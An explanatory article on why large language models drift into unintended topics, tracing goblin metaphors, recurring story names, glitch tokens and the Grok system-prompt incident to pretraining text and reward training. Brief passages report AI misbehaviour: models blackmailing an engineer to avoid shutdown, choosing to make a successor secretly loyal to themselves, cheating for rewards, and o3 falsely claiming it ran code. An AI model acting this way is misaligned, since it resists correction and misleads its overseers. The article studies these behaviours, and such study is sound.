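# Why large language models drift into topics their developers did not intend

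## What topic drift is, and how a model acquires habits nobody chose

Topic drift occurs when a large language model raises a subject, or returns to it, more often than the user's request or the developer's instructions warrant. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, from late 2025, the models behind ChatGPT put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors more and more often. Earlier in 2025, researchers at Anthropic connected pairs of copies of its model Claude Opus 4 and let them talk freely. By the thirtieth turn, most of the conversations had reached the subject of cosmic unity or collective consciousness.

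A count of mentions can establish drift only with a baseline for comparison, since an essay on folklore may need the word "goblin" thirty times and a reply about a tax form doesn't need it at all. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, a review of the stock phrases of current models. They define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need", and they ask for a baseline of language that serves similar purposes and audiences. Their definition includes canned praise and formulaic openings, which have too little subject matter to count as topic drift. But topic drift includes cases that a count of phrases would miss, because a model can return to the same subject in different words each time.

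### Three kinds of drift

The most familiar kind of topic drift is a subject that keeps coming up in ordinary answers. *Claude Mythos is particularly fond of Mark Fisher and Thomas Nagel* (Carrigan, 2026) quotes an example from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model. The model brought up the British cultural theorist Mark Fisher in several unrelated conversations about philosophy. When users asked for more, it gave replies such as "I was hoping you'd ask about Fisher."

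Fiction provides a better-measured case. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models from four developers for a total of 20,000 stories, with prompts as simple as "Write a story." A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories and a character named Elias in 26.5%. A single lighthouse would not be evidence of drift, since every story needs a setting. This pattern counts as drift because it differs from human writing. The name Elias was about 900 times as frequent in the models' stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels.

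A long conversation can also slide towards one theme, as those between the paired copies of Claude did. Each message may follow sensibly from the one before, so a reader who saw only two neighbouring messages might find nothing odd. Comparing the end of the conversation with its beginning reveals the drift.

In an abrupt jump, by contrast, the model switches to an unrelated subject within a single answer. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares models before and after a modification, and the differences it lists include a shift to legal gossip and K-pop beyond the scope of the prompt. It also lists more false statements, contradictions and absurd scenes, so the stray subjects look like one symptom of a general loss of quality rather than a specific tendency to bring up K-pop.

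Some abrupt jumps have nothing to do with training. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a server fault in August 2025 that occasionally made Claude give a high probability to pieces of text that should almost never appear. Some users who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the reply, until engineers reversed the change that caused the fault. In February 2024, ChatGPT recommended a jazz album to one user and then repeated "Happy listening" more than a dozen times, according to Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)*. xAI's chatbot, Grok, sent users gibberish in August 2026, which the company called a temporary bug, according to OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026). Gibberish has no topic, so these incidents are borderline cases of topic drift,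 but they are a reason to check the servers first when a model's output changes abruptly.

### What does not count as drift

Topic drift is different from making a false statement on the right topic. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes reported running code on its own external MacBook Pro. No such machine existed, but the report was still about the task. Drift can be accurate, and everything Claude Mythos Preview wrote about Mark Fisher may have been true.

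Output that a user deliberately provoked does not count as topic drift either. McLaughlin and Holmes report in *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* that a "bad actor" got the clothing company Gap's shopping chatbot to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. The developer had not wanted the chatbot to discuss those subjects, but the user had asked about them.

The third exclusion is output caused by a developer's instruction, which is the hardest to recognise from outside because users do not normally see the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the conversation. The test case is an earlier incident with Grok. On 14 May 2025, Grok repeatedly answered users of the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported that a baseball podcast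 got one of these replies when it asked for a Baltimore Orioles player's statistics. Newsday (2025) described similar replies to questions about video games and the return of the name HBO. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and received a paragraph on attacks against white farmers.

xAI explained the episode on X the next day. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, the company wrote, somebody had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok response bot. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated xAI's policies. The company added that the change had circumvented its review process for prompts, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported, and it promised to publish Grok's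 system prompts and to tighten the review.

This account rests largely on the company's word, and VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* found it far from precise about the culprit and the technical details. Grok's behavior fits the account, however. Golbeck noted that chatbot answers usually vary at random, whereas Grok's made nearly identical points every time, and concluded that someone had "hard-coded" them. The replies also began suddenly and had apparently stopped by the following day. A habit learned in training normally arrives with a new version of the model, and it does not disappear when someone restores a few lines of text.

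Golbeck suspected that whoever made the change had also made a mistake, so that the response came up far more often than intended. If so, a strict reader of the definition could count the excess as drift. The case still belongs with instructions, because the subject came from text that a person wrote, and reversing the change was enough to stop the responses.

Other incidents have mixed causes. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". CBS News reported that Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which would mean users provoked the comments. But NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI also withdrew a directive it had given the chatbot. Without the full prompts and conversations, nobody outside the company can say how much the users and the directive each contributed.

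### How a model is made

These exclusions leave a tendency that no user requested and no instruction mentions. Going through the steps that produce an answer helps explain how a model can acquire such a tendency.

Development begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs a vast body of text through the model. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and calculates an error called the loss. The standard loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example "to be or not to …". If the model gives "be" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If it gives "the" a high probability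 and "be" only 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model to make "be" more probable. Very many such adjustments produce a base model, which can continue almost any document.

A model outputs probabilities for the next token, and a step called sampling turns them into text. The system draws one token at random, weighted by probability, adds it to the text and has the model compute the next set of probabilities. Always taking the most probable token tends to produce repetitive writing, as CSET notes. Drawing from the full range occasionally produces nonsense. Anthropic's postmortem describes a common compromise called top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. This removes tokens that would be absurd in context, but it doesn't filter by subject, so it keeps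 "goblin" if the model has given the word a fair probability as a metaphor.

A base model continues documents and does not reliably answer questions, so developers follow pretraining with post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply example conversations, and the model learns to imitate the assistant's responses. The examples demonstrate a way of answering, using whatever subjects they happen to include. Some show the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but developers cannot write examples to rule out every harmless subject that would be out of place in an answer.

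Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores instead of examples to copy. The model writes answers, people or another program score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score, called the reward signal, often applies to the answer as a whole. If a clear and friendly answer also mentions a lighthouse, training on its high score makes mentions of lighthouses a little more likely too. Over many answers, such accidental effects tend to cancel out, unless answers that mention lighthouses tend to score higher because of it.

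Developers add the system prompt last, when the model is already in use. It can be powerful, as the Grok incident showed, but the model still processes it as text. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still predicting the next word. Developers can use the prompt to restrain a habit after they notice it. OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to its coding tool Codex, but that instruction covered only one subject and came after the subject had become a nuisance.

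### Why no stage settles the subject

None of these stages contains a list of permitted topics. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and a company can tell a shopping chatbot to keep to shopping. But a general assistant must be able to discuss lighthouses and goblins with anyone who asks, so a list of permitted topics would have to include nearly everything. Developers want the model to choose topics that suit the occasion, and they rely on its learned probabilities for that.

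Language models write about some topics much more often than others, even when the prompt doesn't suggest one. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave sixteen models openings with no topic, such as "Actually," or a single punctuation mark, and collected 256,000 continuations. The topics varied by model family. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%. Meta's Llama models leaned towards literature (9.1%), and Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions. Religious content made up 4.6% of the output from DeepSeek's models and less than 0.05% from GPT-OSS.

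These figures show that a model writes about some subjects more often than others when nothing in the prompt selects one. They do not measure drift in everyday use, because the prompts left out the formatting that marks a text as a chat. Kwon and Zou observed that with this formatting, the output is often just a question about what the user has in mind.

Post-training can further narrow the range of topics a model produces, even if nobody picked the topics that become more common. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compares a base model with its post-trained version on eight vague prompts, with fifty answers from each model to each prompt. In every domain, the post-trained model produced fewer distinct topics and returned to its most common topic more often.

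### How a slight bias becomes visible

Even a very small preference is enough to produce a noticeable habit, because a model makes its choices over and over. Suppose that a model has a 0.5% chance of using a certain off-topic image in any one sentence. The chance that a given sentence is free of the image is 0.995. The chance that all forty sentences of a long answer are free of it is 0.995 multiplied by itself forty times:

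1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.818 = 0.182

The image therefore appears in about 18% of forty-sentence answers. Someone who reads five such answers has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. At a rate of 0.1% per sentence, the share of answers with the image falls to about 4%, and at 1% it rises to about 33%.

The calculation assumes that the chance stays at 0.5% until the image first appears. Later mentions do not affect the 18%, but they matter to the reader. After the first mention, the image is part of the text the model predicts from, and if that makes a second mention more likely, the affected answers will contain the image several times.

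A tester who looks at single sentences would find nothing wrong in 199 out of 200, and an answer with one stray metaphor can still be correct and useful. A habit can therefore pass a developer's checks and still annoy regular users within a week. OpenAI wrote that no failing test had pointed to the goblins.

The arithmetic is the same whatever produced the 0.5%. There are four explanations for it, which can be combined. The first is that the model picks up its favourite subjects from the text it was first trained on. The second is that the rewards in later training favour those subjects, often by accident. The third is that the subjects come from the persona, the character the model plays when it answers as an assistant, which has its own interests and manner. The fourth is that a small leaning can grow during a conversation because each reply becomes material for the next.

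The explanations differ on whether the model acquires the tendency before or after it becomes an assistant, and on whether anyone can trace the tendency to particular training documents. They also differ on what researchers should expect to see inside a model while it drifts.

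## The view that drift comes from the text the model first learned from

The simplest explanation of drift is that the unwanted topics are already in the pretraining text. Subjects appear together in that text an enormous number of times, and a model must learn these pairings to predict the text well. They include pairings that no developer has read or would endorse.

This follows from the way the loss works. Suppose that in a certain kind of passage, a certain word comes next a fraction *q* of the time, and the model gives it a probability *p*. If all the other tokens count as one alternative, the average loss is

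−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

This is lowest when *p* equals *q*. If one in 200 news pages switches to a gambling advertisement, the best prediction at that point is a 0.5% chance of such an advertisement. The formula has no term for whether the advertisement belonged there.

*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a page from a Chinese news site in mC4, a public collection of web text. Most of the content was normal, but the top and bottom of the page were full of spam, and one gambling phrase appeared 67 times. The paper estimates that 2–3% of the Chinese content in open datasets like mC4 is similarly polluted. A model trained on enough of these pages learns to associate news with gambling.

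### Why filters miss most associations

Developers filter their pretraining text mostly to remove harmful material. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the documentation for its open-weight models, describes a filter for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Text about goblins and lighthouses is harmless, so such a filter is not designed to remove it.

A keyword filter also requires someone to name the unwanted subject in advance. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering out knowledge relevant to biological weapons, uses a list of terms such as "pathogen" as its first stage. Documents with enough listed terms go to a trained classifier, which evaluates their meaning. Documents without any of the terms stay in the training set without further review. This works for a subject with a distinctive vocabulary that the developer already worries about, but nobody would have thought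 to list the name Elias.

Filters that judge text more broadly also miss some unsafe text. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of pretraining filters, reports that the filters let through an advertisement for cannabis gummies that two safety classifiers, Llama-Guard and MD-Judge, classified as unsafe. The audit warns that models trained on such advertisements tend to repeat brand names and purchase phrases when they answer questions about drugs.

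Even better filters would struggle to remove an association, because it usually isn't in any single document. A fantasy novel, a programmer's joke about gremlins in the machine and a review of a role-playing game are all reasonable things to train on. The model's tendency to mention gremlins depends on how many such texts there are and what surrounds the word in them, and a filter that scores documents one at a time measures neither. Deleting every mention would remove the tendency, but the model could then tell users little about what a gremlin is. The same problem arises with more serious subjects. One annotator in the audit opposed removing a practical medical passage because people with the condition would lose health information.

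### Tokens that were missing from the training text

An early demonstration that pretraining text can produce bizarre changes of subject came from research on the vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens a model can read and write. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) grouped the tokens of OpenAI's GPT-2 and related models by meaning and kept finding the same strange strings, including "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitromeFan". When they asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute".

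They then asked an early instruction-following version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. A few thousand looked suspect, and they tried these again on ChatGPT, which left 374. They called about 241 of these "merely confused". Most were fragments of familiar words, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT repeated as "sovereignty". The remaining 133 or so were "truly weird". GPT-3 responded to these with evasions, insults and subjects that nobody had raised. It answered one request to repeat a string with "You are a banana." When asked to repeat "Dragonbound", it answered all twelve wordings of the request with the single word "Deity".

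The likely cause is a mismatch between two bodies of text. Before pretraining, the developer builds the vocabulary, usually by byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single bytes, joins the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. A string needs only to be frequent in the sample to be included.

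Some usernames were very frequent. Readers who commented on *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*, the LessWrong copy of the post, traced several of the strings to the leaderboard of r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, one number per post. The programmer Simon Willison says the token "davidjl" may come from davidjl123, a member who made 163,477 posts there. If the sample for the vocabulary contained these names, the joining procedure would have given them their own tokens.

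The developer then trained the model on more carefully selected text. Posts that contain only a number are obvious candidates for removal, and the usernames probably disappeared with them. The tokens remained because the vocabulary was already fixed. Byte-pair encoding also keeps the intermediate tokens it creates while building longer ones. "TheNitrome" was a step toward "TheNitromeFan" and kept its own place in the vocabulary, even though it almost never occurs alone.

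The model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them to make the token useful wherever it appears in the text. If a token never appears, its embedding can stay close to its random starting values. (The details differ in GPT-2 because it uses the same numbers to read tokens and to predict them.) When a user later types the username, the program that splits text into tokens produces the token that was missing from the training text, and the rest of the model receives numbers it never learned to use.

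Rumbelow and Watkins offered the mismatch only as a "possible, partial explanation", and the part about r/counting is the commenters' inference. But the pattern also appears in models other than OpenAI's early ones. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) surveys many models and presents a way to detect under-trained tokens automatically from a model's embeddings and the settings of its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Researchers can now find these tokens without waiting for a strange reply.

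The new vocabulary OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o had a different set of odd tokens. Zhang and colleagues had a panel of experts label its Chinese tokens of more than two characters. The panel classed 773 of them, or 46.6%, as polluted, including 459 related to online gambling and 219 to adult content. GPT-4o repeated normal Chinese tokens 96.0% of the time but polluted ones only 54.2%. GPT-4 Turbo, whose older vocabulary had no polluted tokens, repeated both groups perfectly. GPT-5 uses the same vocabulary as GPT-4o.

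The wrong answers to polluted tokens are more informative than "You are a banana", because they tend to contain other polluted tokens. Zhang and colleagues suggest that spam phrases appeared side by side in the pretraining text and that later training hardly changed what the model had learned about them, so a prompt containing one phrase leads the model to produce others. This would be a clear case of a learned association surviving into a finished assistant, but the direct evidence is thin, since they checked the idea only briefly, using the news site with the 67 repetitions.

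The researchers also tried to estimate how much spam GPT-4o had learned from. Byte-pair encoding adds frequent strings to the vocabulary early, so a token's position in the vocabulary roughly indicates its frequency. After measuring this relationship in public datasets, they estimated that pages related to one adult film actress made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training text. This estimate assumes that the text used to build the vocabulary resembles the text used for pretraining. The two can differ, which is why under-trained tokens exist, so the true share could be far lower.

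Anomalous tokens are still common in current models if they are defined more broadly. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in ten models and counted a token as a "glitch" if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, 29,451 tokens failed, or 11.86% of the vocabulary. These failures don't show that most of the tokens are under-trained, since a model can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters. But some failures do change the subject. When a user wrote "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, as one word, a model described a game about building forts. When the name had a space in the middle, the model described the library correctly.

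Tang and colleagues fixed 85.10% of glitch tokens on average, without retraining the model, by replacing each one with several ordinary tokens that spell the same string. The user's text stayed the same, so the fault in those cases lay in how the model handled the single token.

Under-trained tokens, however, explain only a narrow class of drift, which occurs when a user types an odd string or a document contains one. "Goblin" is an ordinary English word that a model meets in many contexts during training. If the pretraining text causes drift toward goblins, it must do so through something the model learned about them, and the evidence for that has to come from research on something other than under-trained tokens.

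### Experiments that change the text

The most direct test of this view is to train several models on text that differs in one respect and compare their behavior. Nobody appears to have done this with goblins, but researchers have done it with stories and articles about artificial intelligence, to find out whether training a model on text about misbehaving AI makes it misbehave. They call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against the intentions of the people responsible for the system.

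In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards. Each learned from about 500 billion tokens of web text, then from 50 billion in midtraining, a late stage of pretraining that uses higher-quality material. One model got the ordinary text. For another, the researchers removed documents about AI using a blocklist, which flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, and replaced them with other documents. The remaining two got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents equal to about 1% of the total. AI systems chose bad actions in the documents for one model and good actions in those for the other. The synthetic documents were written as news articles, research papers, science fiction and film plots.

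The researchers then gave the models two sets of short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, the model designs its own successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's values instead of the developer's. The synthetic documents described situations like those in the first set. The second set came from textbook chapters and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

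| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% is the most impressive result, because the model had seen no documents written for those questions. Adding stories of bad AI had a much weaker effect, raising the rate by six percentage points on the matched questions and not at all on the others. The filtered model is better evidence that ordinary web text does harm, because it chose the misaligned action less often on both sets of questions. Training is expensive, so the researchers could not repeat each run to see how much the results vary by chance.

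All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, but they still behaved differently. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on extra text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra text about misbehaving AI also ended up better than the ordinary one, so the harmful tendency from its extra documents did not simply persist through post-training.

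Other work supports the idea that descriptions of AI can shape a model's behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which documents stating that language models cheat to get rewards made models cheat more, and documents stating the opposite made them cheat less.

### How much survives later training

Commercial models go through far more post-training than the models in these experiments did. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test on a model about the size of its o4-mini. The researchers trained copies on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, either the good or the bad ones, and then trained them to reason about mathematics and code. On multiple-choice questions like the original ones, the copies still differed in the expected direction, though by less. On more realistic tests, including conversations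 and agentic tasks, they showed no consistent difference.

In that test, both copies scored as well as or better on the conversation tests than a model trained on neither set of documents. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made the subject of alignment more prominent, however the AI in them behaved. If so, extra text on a subject could make a model focus on it more without reproducing the text's attitude. Nobody has tested whether such a model also brings up the subject more often.

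Anthropic's earlier models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The company came to blame "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as Gulf News reported in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, with no examples of a model using tools on its own. The researchers think that in a situation this training did not cover, Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations about AI learned from its pretraining text. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

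To test this, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Anthropic's intended character for Claude and on stories about admirable AI systems. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and they report that improvements of this kind lasted through reinforcement learning. This does not directly contradict OpenAI's result, because OpenAI used different documents and deliberately left safety training out of its test.

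The best argument for applying these results to topic drift is probably the idea that a model falls back on its pretraining text wherever later training leaves a gap. Post-training hardly addresses harmless subjects, so the gap there is very wide. This is still an argument by analogy, because the experiments measured which action a model chose, not which subject it raised.

A small amount of later training can override what a model has read, if that training bears on the same choice. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a large model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning crews to trading runs. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated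 the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples changed to favour the lower price over the charter, the rate fell to 13%.

The model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model quoted phrases from the charter in its reasoning and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had missed some of the rules or ignored them. The conversations may matter more than the choices for explaining topic drift, because they show that a model can keep talking about material from its early training after that material has stopped guiding its decisions.

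### Why similar text leads to different topics

The main objection to this explanation is that developers train on largely similar web text, yet their models drift to different subjects. OpenAI's models drifted towards goblins, and paired copies of Claude towards cosmic unity. Kwon and Zou found that favourite topics differed by model family. If the text fully explained the drift, the topics should be much more alike.

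The texts that different models learn from may be less similar than they look. Zhang and colleagues report that polluted tokens make up 46.6% of the long Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary, compared with 1.00% in the vocabulary of Qwen's models and 0.17% in DeepSeek's. These figures describe only the text used to build the vocabularies, but they suggest that developers collect or clean their data very differently. Developers also choose how much code, fiction and scientific writing to include.

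Defenders of the explanation can also concede that the text does not fix the theme. On this version, pretraining supplies the options and later stages choose among them. Suppose that a model has a starting probability *p*₀ of using some image in a sentence, and that later training multiplies the odds by *k*. The new probability is

*p*₁ = *k p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀ + *k p*₀)

If an image starts with a probability of 0.02%, a push that multiplies its odds by 25 raises that to about 0.5%, enough for a noticeable habit. The same push would raise an image ten times rarer in the text to only about 0.05%. The text therefore affects which subjects a small push can turn into a habit, even if it doesn't determine which subjects get the push.

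This version is more plausible but harder to refute, because the pretraining text contains almost every subject. Testing it requires measuring how often the base model raises the subject before post-training.

Themes that models from different developers share, such as Hamilton and Mimno's lighthouses, fit the explanation better, and shared training text is an obvious candidate for the cause. But a model that merely matched the frequencies in its text would not use the name Elias so much more often than contemporary novelists do. Either the pretraining text differs greatly from those novels, perhaps because it already contains many stories written by AI, or something after pretraining amplified the name. Claude Mythos Preview's repeated references to Mark Fisher raise the same problem. The web contains far more about Plato and Kant than about Fisher, so name frequency alone cannot explain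 why the model kept returning to him.

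## The view that drift comes from rewards in later training

The reward signal could amplify a name such as Elias after pretraining. On this view, the people or programs that score a model's answers give higher scores to those with a certain word or image, usually without anyone intending it, and training makes the model use that word or image more often. The best-documented example is the goblins, which OpenAI traced to a reward for a playful style of writing.

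### How OpenAI traced the goblins

The investigation began in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was overfamiliar and OpenAI started checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The timing suggested that the new model was responsible, but users might also have been asking about different things. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rate, so these percentages don't show how many users would have seen the word "goblin".

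The rise did not look alarming at the time. A few months later, employees and users noticed a bigger rise in GPT-5.4, and a second analysis measured where the creatures appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which the company implemented with a system prompt. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Its published parts don't mention creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". By these figures, the average Nerdy response mentioned "goblin" about 78 times as often as the average non-Nerdy response.

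OpenAI argued that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly. This is a good argument against the idea that goblins had become more common in everything the model read. It is weaker against the idea that the model learned during pretraining that playful, nerdy people talk about goblins, because that association would also appear mainly when a prompt asked for a playful nerd.

According to a chart from OpenAI, mentions of goblins under the Nerdy personality rose by 3,881% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They rose by 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default personality, and fell under Efficient and Professional. If the Nerdy prompt stayed the same between the two versions, the rise under that personality must have come at least partly from a change in how the model responded to the prompt.

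OpenAI therefore looked at the rewards. It used its coding tool Codex to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning, matching those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to give higher scores to the answers containing either word.

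Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that goblins only appeared more often in tasks that earn high scores. It doesn't prove that the word itself raised the scores, since the answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. Training would make the word more common in either case. The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets and doesn't measure how much the scores differed. OpenAI called the rewards for creature metaphors "particularly high" but did not give the size of the difference.

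OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it still had to explain the goblins that appeared without the prompt. It found that as mentions of goblins rose with the prompt during training, they rose "by nearly the same relative proportion" without it. This rules out the prompt as the only cause and suggests that the habit transferred to responses without the prompt. The evidence is still a correlation, and something else in the same training could have raised both rates. A training run without the Nerdy reward would have been a more direct test, but OpenAI reported no such run.

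The near-equal rise is also hard to reconcile with the chart, where the figure is 64% for the default personality and 3,881% for Nerdy. The near-equal rise was measured in a model during training, whereas the chart compares two released versions in everyday use. OpenAI did not explain the discrepancy.

### What a small reward does to a rare word

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because a model that pursues reward without restraint can end up writing nonsense that happens to score well. For a given prompt, training then tries to maximise the average of

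*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* ln[*p*(*y*|*x*) / *p*₀(*y*|*x*)]

over the answers the model writes. Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is an answer and *r*(*x*, *y*) is its reward. The starting model gives the answer a probability *p*₀(*y*|*x*), and the trained model gives it *p*(*y*|*x*). The number *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another.

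The best possible solution is

*p*(*y*|*x*) = *p*₀(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*) / *Z*(*x*)

where *Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. To see why, substitute the solution back into the objective. The objective becomes *β* ln *Z*(*x*), which training cannot change, minus *β* times the divergence between the model and this solution. It is therefore highest when the two are identical.

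Suppose that the starting model uses a certain motif in 0.2% of its answers, and that answers with the motif receive 0.3 more reward than answers without it. Let *β* be 0.1. *Z*(*x*) is the same for both kinds of answer, so it cancels out of the odds, which grow by a factor of exp(0.3/0.1) = exp(3) ≈ 20.1:

0.002/0.998 × 20.1 ≈ 0.0403

0.0403 / 1.0403 ≈ 0.039

The motif now appears in about 3.9% of answers, or one in 26, up from one in 500. The factor of 20.1 corresponds to the multiplier *k* in the discussion of pretraining text.

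The odds grow exponentially with the reward, so modest differences in reward have very different results. With the same *β*, a bonus of 0.1 would multiply the odds by 2.7, close to the first rise in "goblin". A bonus of 0.37 would multiply them by 40, close to the rise under Nerdy. These are only illustrations, since OpenAI has published neither its bonus nor its penalty. The penalty matters just as much. If *β* were 0.05 instead of 0.1, a bonus of 0.3 would raise the motif from 0.2% to about 45%.

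Actual training usually stops before it reaches the best solution, and some developers use a very weak penalty or none, but the formula is still a useful guide to the direction of the change. It also implies that a habit must originate in the starting model, because a reward can only multiply an existing probability, and an image that the starting model never produces is never rewarded.

### Why the habit spreads to other contexts

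Taken literally, the formula predicts that goblin mentions would increase only under the Nerdy personality. It treats each prompt separately, so when answers with goblins get no bonus, the best solution is to mention goblins exactly as often as before.

A real model cannot adjust its answers to one prompt in isolation, because it uses the same parameters for all of them. Each training step changes those parameters in the direction that makes the rewarded answer more likely under the Nerdy prompt. Call this direction *g*ₙ, and call the direction that would make goblins more likely without the prompt *g*₀. A step of size *η* then changes the log-probability of goblins without the prompt by approximately

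*η* (*g*ₙ · *g*₀)

The product in brackets is positive if the two directions overlap. Some overlap is likely, since the model is writing the same word in the same language, often in answer to similar questions. If the training for ordinary conversations does not penalise stray mentions of goblins, nothing reverses the change.

This also suggests why the two rates might rise in proportion. If a step adds the same amount to the log-odds in both contexts, it multiplies two small probabilities by the same factor. A habit's rate could double from 2% to 4% with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.02% to 0.04% without it, but most users of the default personality would not notice.

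An experiment by outside researchers shows that transfer depends heavily on the circumstances. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) told a small model, Qwen3-4B, to be a nerdy mentor and always include a goblin, then had it answer 10,000 varied requests. When asked for the time in Perth, for example, it mentioned the ancient wisdom of the goblins. They kept the answers that contained the word "goblin" and used them to fine-tune Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B under many different system prompts. They then tested whether goblins appeared under other prompts.

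After training under "You are a helpful assistant", the Llama model mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under other prompts. But when the training prompt described a distinctive character, the habit hardly spread to other prompts. After training under the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, for example, the rate was on average 61.9 percentage points lower under other prompts than under the training prompt.

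The result changed when the model had already learned to mention goblins with no system prompt. The table shows average rates for three character prompts.

| Goblin training | With the character prompt | With other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Under the character prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then under the character prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

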